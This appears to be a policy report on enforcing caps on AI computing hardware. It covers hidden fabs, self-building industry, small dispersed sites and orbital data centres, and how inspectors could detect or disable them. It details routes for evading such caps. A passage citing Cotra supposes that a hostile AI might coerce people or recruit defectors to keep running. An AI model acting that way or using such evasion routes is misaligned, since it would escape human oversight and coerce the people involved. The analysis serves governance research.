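Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in October that self-replicating data centres were "within grasp", according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build the data centres. Asked whether permits and parts were the real obstacles, he replied that robots could make more of the parts and that this would end the shortage "over a long period of time". He also said that memory makers were slow to expand because they remembered nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories, a problem that robots would not solve directly.

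Altman has made similar forecasts before, including one at a conference in Dubai (Dayanand, *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*). The work under way is more modest. In May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, he announced that OpenAI was hiring robotics engineers, initially to help skilled workers build data centres and power grids. No data centre has copied itself, and no robots run a chip factory on their own.

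Robots that assemble AI servers exist. In October, Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Hon Hai, the Taiwanese manufacturer also called Foxconn, had made progress in using robots to assemble the GB300 NVL72, a rack of AI chips sold as one machine. According to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("The machines that make the machines", 2026), the robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before delivery. They had to place a busbar, a metal bar that carries current, screw it down at 16 points, and plug in four cables with very little room for error.

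| Task | Success rate | Target | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the busbar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in four cables | 90–95% | Not given | 160 seconds, at 40 per cable | 72 seconds |

If the success rate for cables applies to each cable separately, the robots get all four right on the first try on 66% to 81% of trays. ServerNews also reports that the system is not ready for mass use, partly because the robots have trouble coordinating. A test tray is also a small part of the job. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in the company's *Built in Fort Worth* that a GB300 system has 1.5 million parts and weighs two tons.

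Foxconn also planned to use humanoid robots at its new server factory in Houston. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA* gave the first quarter of 2026 as their expected start in production, but in October ServerNews still described their use only as an announced plan. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says wheeled humanoids already pick and place parts, handle objects with two arms and fasten screws in a partner's factories.

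None of these robots adds to the world's supply of chips, because the processors arrive finished. They are more relevant to the repair of hidden servers, where speed and first-time success matter less. A factory loses money if a robot takes 160 seconds over a 72-second job. At a hidden site that replaces a handful of parts a year, the robot can work slowly and try again if a plug does not go in. However, it would have to handle many kinds of server, while the Nvidia and Foxconn robots practised on one kind of tray.

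### How many people would still be needed

Cotra thinks that milestones short of full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy. One kind is a drop in the number of people that an AI population still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions, and wants researchers to map who does what in the supply chain to track the number as it falls. Another is a drop in how skilled those people must be. An AI system with enough knowledge could direct untrained workers who wore cameras and earpieces.

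Cotra and Lee agree that this arrangement could come well before full self-sufficiency. Lee thinks it might be technically possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. They disagree about how many people it would need. Cotra asks whether millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks not, because the remaining jobs are scattered, such as working at a particular mine in Chile, or climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a floor to connect a cable.

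The number matters to Cotra because a hostile AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might find enough willing defectors or coerce enough people. It also matters for a compute cap, because inspectors rely on employees to report violations. Suppose each worker at a secret fab has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A report within the year is almost certain with 2,000 workers, but the chance falls to about 39% with 50. The people in Lee's scattered jobs would be little help to inspectors, because miners and line workers can supply a secret fab without knowing that it exists.

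### Older chips in larger numbers

An evader could make simpler chips than the best fabs do and use more of them. The industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) compares computer models of an AI chip on an old process, 28 nanometres, and a current one, 3 nanometres. The new version performs about 9.1 trillion operations per joule of energy, 3.5 times as many as the old version's 2.6 trillion. The difference is far greater for the same area of silicon. A 300-millimetre wafer filled with the old design would perform about 190 trillion operations a second, while a wafer of the new design would perform about 51,000 trillion, over 260 times as many.

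The V100, made on an intermediate 12-nanometre process, is about as large as the 5-nanometre H100. The H100 is about eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers, so it does about eight times as much per wafer. It is rated at 700 watts against the V100's 300, so it does about 3.4 times as much per joule. These ratios are close to what we would expect from the change in transistors alone. According to *Defying Moore*, moving a circuit from 12 to 5 nanometres shrinks it to 22% of its area and roughly halves its delay, which together give a ninefold gain per wafer.

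The table applies these ratios to 16 H100s, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Together, the H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, and their processors take up about a fifth of a wafer.

| Process | Power to match 16 H100s | Wafers, if every chip works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (H100) | 16 kW | 0.2 |
| 12 nm | 54 kW | 1.4 |
| 28 nm | 56 kW | 47 |

The 28-nanometre row is a rough estimate. It treats the H100 as though it were as efficient as a 3-nanometre chip, and the model behind it describes chips that run finished AI models on small devices. The two versions differ in design as well as transistor size, so 47 wafers is probably too many. The power figure may be too low, because *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) finds that AI chips spend most of their energy on memory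 and moving data, and a job spread over more chips moves more data. Even at 100 kilowatts, though, the site would be hard to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a load of that size looks like that of a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

Good design can make up for some of the gap. *Defying Moore* presents a specialised 12-nanometre chip that outperforms the H100 in simulation. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) reports that a 40-nanometre chip did more work per unit of area than two competitors made at 12 and 16 nanometres. Newer transistors speed up arithmetic but don't help while a processor is waiting for data. *Defying Moore* therefore estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes typical language-model work at most 2.9 times as fast.

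That estimate assumes the old chip has the same fast memory as the new one, which an evader would struggle to obtain. Enough ordinary memory might work instead. Sixteen H100s can read about 54 terabytes a second from their memory, as much as roughly 1,200 standard PC memory modules combined. Anyone can buy or salvage such modules, but the builder would have to connect more than a thousand of them to many small processors, and passing data between them would slow training.

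Cost is a weaker obstacle for someone evading the limits than for a business. CSET's *AI Chips* estimated in 2020 that AI work could cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips than on leading AI chips. A company could not compete at that cost, but a government that wanted one forbidden model might accept the lower part of that range.

Lithography remains the main difficulty. Fabs need immersion machines to print the finest layers at 28 nanometres, and China, after years of effort, makes about five of these machines a year. An electron beam can draw patterns straight onto a wafer without masks or immersion lenses, but it is far slower than immersion lithography because it traces each pattern bit by bit.

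A much older process would not need immersion machines but would use far more silicon. At 250 nanometres, the standard of the late 1990s, features are nine times as wide as at 28, so each transistor takes up about 80 times the area. Switching it takes roughly 56 times the energy, because it holds nine times the charge per volt and runs at two and a half times the voltage. On this rough calculation, matching 16 H100s would take about 3 megawatts and 3,800 wafers, and more still because the older transistors switch more slowly. A small plant that finished ten wafers a week could make the 28-nanometre chips in five weeks but would need seven years to make the 250-nanometre ones.

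### Secret fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out secret fabs for now but expect them to become feasible as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a violation. If the requirement fell tenfold, an evader would need about five wafers at 28 nanometres instead of 47.

They expect hidden data centres to weaken a cap before secret fabs do, because a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. This is a good argument when comparing one fab with one data centre, but it is weaker over time, because one fab can supply many data centres and closing it does not recover the chips it has already shipped.

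An evader might not need to build a fab. Many ordinary plants make chips for cars and appliances on processes around 28 nanometres or older, and a plant that finishes 10,000 wafers a month produces 47 in less than four hours. The owner would need a suitable design, a set of masks and some way of hiding the batch from the staff. Hiding it would be easier if machines ran the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help to expose a new secret fab. Inspectors would also have to check what registered fabs make in order to catch a secret batch.

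## How fast could a self-building industry outgrow a cap?

A single machine-run fab can add chips to a hidden stock only at a steady rate. If machines also build the next fab, along with the robots and power plants it needs, the stock can grow exponentially, and its doubling time determines how long a compute cap holds. No such industry exists yet, but two sets of estimates suggest that it might double in about a year once machines can do all the work.

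### Robots that pay for themselves

Davidson and Hadshar made the earlier estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They report that the world's robot population most recently took six years to double. They ask how much faster it would grow if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, with machines otherwise no better than today's.

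One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods treats factories as machines for making factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced goods worth about 48% of their physical capital, so they would have needed about two years to double that capital if they had made nothing else. Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure because complex factories often take more than a year to build and robots would have to replace human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital. But factories without people could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

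Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and as well as the best workers might produce six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. That price depends on the maker spreading the cost of its factory over many years, which an industry that doubles every year can't do. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would also do the planning and design work that people now charge for. Elsewhere in the appendix they expect the first doublings to take "a few years", so one year is near the fast end of their estimates.

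Both methods rely on today's prices. A robot costs $100,000 when robot makers buy only a small share of the world's motors and bearings, but that price doesn't show how fast the supply of bearings could grow.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up later, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. In the studies they collected, costs across the whole economy halved after about three doublings of production. They guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. They look to animals for an upper limit on speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

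### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts instead from what industries buy from one another. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which track purchases among 402 industries, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. The entries are in dollars but are detailed enough to track tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity fairly closely. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s, and John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow.

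A made-up economy with two industries shows how the method works. One industry makes metal, the other makes machines, and nobody consumes anything.

| To make $1 of output a year | Metal used up | Machines needed in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | none | $1.50 |
| Machines | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 million of machines a year. The machine industry uses up $50 million of metal and needs $50 million of machines in its own plants. The metal industry needs $75 million of machines to supply that metal, so the economy has $125 million of machines in use. If a tenth of them wear out each year, $12.5 million of the new machines replace old ones and the other $87.5 million add capacity:

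growth rate = (machines made − machines worn out) ÷ machines in use = (100 − 12.5) ÷ 125 = 70% a year

If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, an economy growing at 70% a year doubles about once a year (0.69 ÷ 0.70). If people took half of the added machines for other purposes, growth would fall to 35% and doubling would take two years. The economy can grow at 70% only while it makes half as much metal as machinery, by value.

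With 402 industries, a similar balance must hold for every product at once:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

A computer then finds the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate. In Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that mix has far more heavy industry than today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Data centres need only 0.5% of output.

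The series adds complications one at a time. These results are for factories that run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1 year |
| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, buildings 6 months | 1.2 years |
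| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 2.1 years at today's working hours. A similar calculation with free labour gives doubling times of between 1 and 1.8 years for fifteen other rich countries. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes factories can drop their offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that need more workers but less equipment. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

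Binder's estimate is more reliable than the one from robot prices because it is based on what industries bought. But both estimates assume that machines can replace every worker, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that might happen. Binder thinks current AI is not close to it. The estimates therefore cover how fast industry could grow once full automation arrives, but don't predict when it will arrive.

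### Slow starts, permits and buildings

Even after full automation, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder measures the size of the economy by its energy output, which takes about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second. A simpler model in the same work starts with a small autonomous sector that receives outside investment. The whole economy doubles in about five years if that investment is 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%.

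That would give governments several years' warning of a national industrial boom. It gives less protection against a small hidden site, which can buy enough machine tools for itself even when there are too few for a whole country.

Building times also slow growth, and they matter more the faster an industry could otherwise grow. Binder gives a simple formula for an industry whose new capital takes L years to come into use:

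g = a × e^(−g × L)

Here g is the actual yearly growth rate and a is the rate without any delay. Suppose an industry could double every year if its new factories opened at once. If each factory takes two years to build, the industry doubles every two years. With the same delay, an industry that could otherwise double every three months would still need a year. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

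Permits can add to these delays. If buildings took two years on average to come into use, Binder's economy would still double in about a year and a half. This fits the statement in Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder that the result holds under heavy regulation. But governments can also refuse permits. Binder replies that another state or country would then allow the robots and become much richer. That is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes the main industrial powers. As Binder points out, those powers would still have to keep the robots and AI systems out of every other country.

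Construction may be a harder obstacle to overcome. In *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Munseob Lee (2026) finds that buildings have become more expensive while equipment has become cheaper. Lee traces about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to falling productivity in the industry. Robots might reverse this decline, but construction makes up the largest share of Binder's fastest-growing economy, so if they didn't, growth would be much slower than estimated.

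### Chip factories as part of the loop

A compute cap limits the number of chips, which might grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or direct robots that produce more chips. In the third, robots mine the materials and build and run the fabs. The new chips run more AI systems, which design better robots and direct them to build more fabs.

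This loop would probably start last because it requires the most physical work. It would also have the longest delays, since training a new model takes about three months while building a fab takes years. But the three authors think there is about an 80% chance that the loop could sustain accelerating growth by itself. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs, so even a small improvement in the robots makes each doubling faster than the last, unless raw materials become harder to obtain. They estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, before it reached the limits of energy on Earth.

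The 80% estimate leaves out regulation and conflict, so it describes what could happen without a cap and can't show that a cap would fail.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disputed whether chips would limit growth in everything else. One expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder answered that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chipmaking capacity. This works if several companies can already make each machine, but less well for EUV lithography, where a single supplier would first have to multiply its capacity. A table of purchases doesn't measure how hard that would be. In a later part, Binder accepts that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains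 are so long.

An industry that waits two years for each new fab would need to be very productive to double its chips every year, according to the formula for building delays. Doubling every two years is a more cautious assumption until fabs can be built faster. Simpler chips made on older processes might multiply faster because they don't need EUV machines.

### A growing stock and a fixed limit

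Sixteen H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If their number grows during the run, the total after t years is

total FLOP = F × D × (2^(t/D) − 1) ÷ 0.69

where F is the number of FLOP the original chips perform in a year and D is the doubling time in years. If T is the time the run would take without growth, the time it takes with growth is

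t = D × log₂(1 + 0.69 × T ÷ D)

For T = 5 and D = 1, this gives about 2.2 years.

| Doubling time | Time to 10^24 FLOP | H100-equivalents at the end | Time to grow from 16 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5 years | 16 | Never |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 44 | 19 years |
| 1 year | 2.2 years | 71 | 9.3 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 127 | 4.6 years |
| 3 months | 1 year | 238 | 2.3 years |

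These times assume that the doubling time already allows for failures and that each new chip joins the run immediately without slowing the others. A real run would take somewhat longer.

Someone could break a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP without a self-building industry. An owner who starts with 16 chips and adds another 16 every year reaches that limit in about 2.3 years, almost as soon as one whose stock doubles every year. Scavenging could supply that many chips, and so could an ordinary 28-nanometre fab that secretly set aside about one wafer a week.

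Exponential growth makes a much bigger difference under the higher limits that other proposals would set.

| Training limit | Adding 16 chips a year | Doubling every year | H100-equivalents after yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 71 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 years | 5.2 years | 570 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 31 years | 8.4 years | 5,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 99 years | 11.8 years | 55,000 |

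### When growth becomes visible

The smallest data centres that satellites reliably find draw about 10 megawatts and hold roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 9.3 doublings above the draft's limit of 16. A hidden stock that started at the limit and doubled every year would take more than nine years to reach this size, and would have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP by then. An evader who needed 10^27 FLOP would therefore become large enough to detect before finishing the run, but one who needed 10^26 or less could finish before reaching that size. An evader who needed only 10^24 FLOP could still fit all the chips into a shipping container at the end of the run.

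A stock of less efficient 28-nanometre chips that initially matched 16 H100s would reach 10 megawatts sooner, after about seven doublings. The factories around them could be even easier to notice. NASA's design for a self-copying lunar factory required 1.7 megawatts, and a similar plant on Earth would need nearly 14 megawatts after three doublings. Unlike a hidden room of servers, an industry that grows by copying itself also has to take in ore, move goods and put up buildings.

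High power use isn't enough to identify a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power steadily day and night, and that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but not every ordinary business that draws 0.1 megawatts.

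An owner could avoid the power company by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is fairly easy at any scale and may look less suspicious as more data centres do the same. But generators need fuel deliveries, and solar panels need land. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, a reasonable figure for a sunny place, 10 megawatts would take about 25 hectares of panels.

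Solar power would also slow growth. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that, with present technology, the solar power industry needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, longer than any other industry in the comparison. Much lighter panels, built to last only a year, might let the energy supply double within weeks. But they would need solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and they would cover just as much ground unless they were more efficient.

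Almost all the electricity a site uses ends up as heat, so each doubling of power use doubles the heat it must get rid of. Burying the site hides the building but not the heat. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they must be nearby, so they are little use for searching a country. Aircraft and drones capture more detail than satellites, but a state hiding something can close its airspace.

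An owner might instead hide the growth by spreading it over many small sites. A hundred containers with 100 H100-equivalents each would hold as many chips as one 10-megawatt data centre without looking like one. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding any given container in a year, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the hundred, and that one might lead them to others. The slow connections between containers would also make it harder to use them all for a single large training run.

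### From a national economy to a hidden site

Binder's one-year doubling time is for an economy with about 400 industries. A hidden site contains only a few of these and has to buy from the rest, so it could grow faster or slower than that. A rich owner could double a small site in a month by buying equipment, but an owner who can't get one essential machine may not be able to expand at all.

Being small could even be an advantage for some kinds of production. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if all its machines were a fifth of the normal size, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. The engineer noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Lithography probably is too, since the patterns on a chip are already about as small as the machine can print.

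Tasks that resist automation are a greater problem for a hidden site than for a country. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. A country could reassign its workers this way, but a secret site would have to recruit them, and each recruit might reveal the site. A site that needed five people at 16 H100-equivalents would need more than 3,000 people at 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless it automated their jobs as it grew.

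The national estimates apply more directly to a state that leaves an agreement openly. Suppose its fabs can make 100,000 H100-equivalents a year when it leaves, and their output then doubles every year. It would make about 144,000 in the first year, compared with 100,000 without growth. Over five years it would make 4.5 million instead of 500,000. A production cap that keeps the starting output low would give the other members a year or two to respond before self-building factories made much difference.

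## What changes when the hardware is in space?

On Earth, inspectors who find a hidden data centre can enter it and cut the power. Satellites are easy to count, but one that held a data centre would be hard to inspect or switch off. Companies have begun testing AI chips in orbit. Later, machines might build hardware from lunar or asteroid material, and that hardware would never pass through a launch site.

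### What has flown and what is planned

Very few AI chips have worked in orbit so far. Starcloud, a start-up near Seattle, flew a single H100 in November 2025. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in space. The satellite carries four TPUs, the AI chips Google uses in its own data centres (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google received its first AI response from the satellite later that month (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

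SpaceX has the largest plans but has not yet launched a data-centre satellite. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, approved up to a million satellites for the company's Starmind project. SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, a tenth by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Smith counts nine companies with similar plans, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's. Starcloud has proposed 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing (Rising, 2026, *Data Centers in Space*).

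SpaceX hopes to launch its first Starmind satellites in 2027. Its AI1 satellite would have about 120 kilowatts for computing on average (Griessel 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). An H100 needs roughly one kilowatt, so one satellite could run about 120 of them, more than seven times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Those chips could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about eight months.

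In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects no more than a pilot fleet. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, putting 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year would take thousands of launches a year. Starship, the rocket SpaceX would use, first reached orbit in September, and Canales calculates that regulators have cleared it for about 145 launches a year. In four independent cost models, computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as computing on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the gap in launches is clear from SpaceX's own figures.

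Even a pilot fleet could exceed a strict cap. If putting 100 gigawatts of computing in space takes 2,000 to 10,000 launches, each launch carries 10 to 50 megawatts, enough for 10,000 to 50,000 H100s. One launch would then carry at least as much computing as the smallest data centres that satellites can reliably detect on the ground.

Plans for the Moon are much vaguer. Starcloud intends to send a prototype into lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). Nobody has built a factory on the Moon yet, but when SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lunar factories could build AI satellites from local material and launch them with an electromagnetic catapult.

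### Power, heat, radiation and repair

Solar panels on satellites in suitable orbits get almost constant sunlight. Google estimates that they can generate up to eight times as much power as panels on Earth, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). If panels on the ground average 40 watts per square metre, panels in orbit could average about 320, and 120 kilowatts would take 375 square metres. Because the satellites generate their own electricity, no power company can cut it off. About half the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout would pass through the Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to pause computing.

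Getting rid of heat is harder. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^−8 × area × temperature⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each square metre of a flat panel with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 1,250 watts from its two sides at 60°C. A 120-kilowatt satellite would therefore need about 100 square metres of radiator, and more to allow for heat from the Sun and the Earth. With the radiator at 20°C, it would need at least 160. Griessel quotes Musk dismissing the "bizarre debate" about radiators because SpaceX already has 10,000 satellites in orbit, but those are communications satellites that each give off far less heat. The calculation suggests that a satellite of this size can be cooled if a large radiator is launched with it.

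Fast particles in space can flip bits in a chip's memory and gradually damage its circuits. Before the launch, Google's researchers tested a TPU in a proton beam. Its high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, and began to behave abnormally at nearly three times the dose they expected a shielded satellite to receive in five years. The prototype is now testing the chips in orbit, but a few months of data can't show how well they will age.

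Lack of repair limits an orbital fleet more than radiation does. Servers on the ground need new parts regularly, but nobody can replace a network card in orbit, so an operator has to build in spares or replace the whole satellite. If satellites last five years, a fleet of a million needs 200,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. A halt to launches would shrink the fleet, just as a production cap is meant to shrink a hidden stock on the ground. Robots that can service satellites would weaken this effect. David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, quotes the FCC as listing servicing and manufacturing among the activities now spreading in space.

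The draft agreement still counts a satellite's chips after the satellite dies. A dead satellite in a low orbit eventually falls and burns up, and radar can confirm that it has gone. But Canales reports that SpaceX also asked to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, and the FCC has postponed a decision on that request. Inspectors could not certify that the chips in those satellites had been destroyed, and a future scavenging robot might reach them.

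### Counting satellites, checking them and switching them off

AI chips are easier to count if they are going to orbit than if they stay on the ground. A few hundred rockets launch each year from a small number of sites, and the launches are easy to observe. SpaceX plans to build its satellites at a single factory in Bastrop, Texas, where inspectors could count the chips before sealing each satellite. They could then check the seals at the launch site.

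A large satellite is hard to hide after launch. A Starmind satellite measures 70 to 75 metres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026), and radars track far smaller objects. SpaceX told the FCC that it shares its satellites' predicted paths about once an hour (*Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, 2026). An inspector with a good telescope could also measure a satellite's solar panels and calculate its maximum power. An operator would need about three hectares of panels, or more than 80 AI1 satellites, to run 10,000 H100s.

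Small groups of chips are easier to disguise. Sixteen H100s need only about 50 square metres of solar panels, and large communications satellites already generate enough power for them. Inspectors would have to look inside these satellites before launch to enforce the draft's limit. They would probably have to exempt military satellites, because governments don't normally let rivals examine their spy satellites. A state could therefore hide a forbidden cluster in a military satellite more easily than in a commercial fleet.

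Checking what a satellite computes is harder, because nobody can visit to read its seals. SpaceX plans to send almost all its data between satellites by laser, and groups of satellites could share a training run without using a ground network. Inspectors could use infrared telescopes to see whether a satellite was computing heavily, but not whether it was training a new model or running an old one. They would need instruments on board, such as Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors.

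These devices would be safer from tampering in orbit than in a data centre. The attacks that worry their designers require someone to open the enclosure, and the owner can't reach it in orbit. A device that inspectors install before launch should stay as they left it until the owner has robots that can do delicate work in space. This would make a cap easier to enforce, and there is still time to install the devices because nearly all the satellites concerned have yet to be built.

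Switching a satellite off is the hardest task. It normally requires the operator's cooperation, since a satellite accepts only commands with the right codes. The FCC licence lets SpaceX use radio as a backup for sending commands, but other governments won't have the codes. They could jam the radio link, but a solar-powered satellite would continue any computation it had already started. They could also shoot the satellite down, but the debris would endanger other satellites, and they could hardly shoot down thousands.

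Expiring licences would avoid this problem, because regulators would only have to stop renewing them. But the state that registers the satellites would have to require hardware that enforces the licences, and that hardware is still untested against physical attack.

### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has more than a hundred member states, including all the main space powers. Several of its articles are relevant to a cap on computing hardware, although its drafters did not have computing in mind.

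| Article | Rule | Effect on a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| VI | States are responsible for their companies' activities in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them | A state can't disclaim a private data centre |
| VIII | The state that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it | Other states have no right to switch it off |
| IX | A state must consult others before an activity that could harmfully interfere with theirs, and they may request consultation | Other states can ask for talks but have no veto |
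| XI | States report the nature, conduct and location of their activities as far as is feasible | The reports need not mention chips |
| XII | Installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies are open to other states' representatives, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | Visitors could see a lunar factory, but the right does not cover satellites in orbit |

The Outer Space Treaty does not limit computing or set up an inspection body. It requires states to consult when their activities might interfere with other activities in space, but a training run does not cause such interference. A cap on computing in space would therefore need its own rules for inspecting hardware before launch and for switching satellites off.

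Such rules would have to bind every country that registers satellites, or an operator could move to one that had not signed. SpaceX's filing mentions operators that "choose to license overseas". National law could also leave gaps. SpaceX argued that the main US environmental law does not apply to operations solely in space, and Smith reports that the FCC considered effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. A national compute cap should therefore explicitly cover satellites, or a company might similarly argue that it does not apply in space.

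### Probes that build from local material

All these controls depend on the hardware coming from Earth. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe probes that would make some of their own hardware. The simplest, an "Explorer", would carry raw material and a 3D printer to make spare parts from designs in its memory. A "Philosopher" could use local material to a limited extent, perhaps to make smaller probes or copies of itself. A "Founder" could build on a large scale, for example to prepare a habitat for people.

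Hein and Baxter note that existing and near-term manufacturing in space mostly produces structural parts. They estimate that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. The estimate is loose because experts disagree widely about how much computing a brain does. Hein later worked with Olivia Borgue on a smaller, nearer-term probe that would copy most of its own mass but rely on Earth for microchips and other complex electronics.

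*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) applies the same rule to a much larger project. One rocket would deliver a base station, four robots called spiders, and a modest stock of supplies, including several thousand circuit boards, to an asteroid several kilometres across. The spiders would crush rock, melt it in solar furnaces, and use the products to build more spiders and simpler machines called helpers. In Jensen's simulation, these machines take 12 years to turn the asteroid into the framework of a rotating space station almost five kilometres across.

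By the end, the number of spiders has doubled about nine and a half times, to 3,000. Each has a locally made body and a circuit board from Earth, so an inspector who removed half the boards at the launch site would halve the number of spiders.

The helpers and other equipment have no such limit. Jensen's simulation produces more than 23,500 of them using 18th- and 19th-century technology. They repeat simple tasks under mechanical programs that work like the pins on a music-box drum. Their numbers could grow without any semiconductors, as long as the spiders kept building them.

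Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to make electronic controls from lunar material as well. Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes, which switch a current by controlling the flow of electrons from a hot wire to a metal plate. A machine can make them from metal and ceramic or glass, without the extremely pure materials and fine printing that chips require, and the Moon's surface is already in a vacuum. Ellery would connect the tubes in analogue neural networks, in which the strength of a current represents a number, because these need fewer parts than a digital computer.

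### Could such crude controls run capable AI?

Vacuum tubes are far too slow and power-hungry to run today's AI models. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token. At ENIAC's speed, each token would take almost 11 months, even if the machine could store the model. Enough ENIACs to match one H100 chip would draw more than a thousand times as much power as humanity uses.

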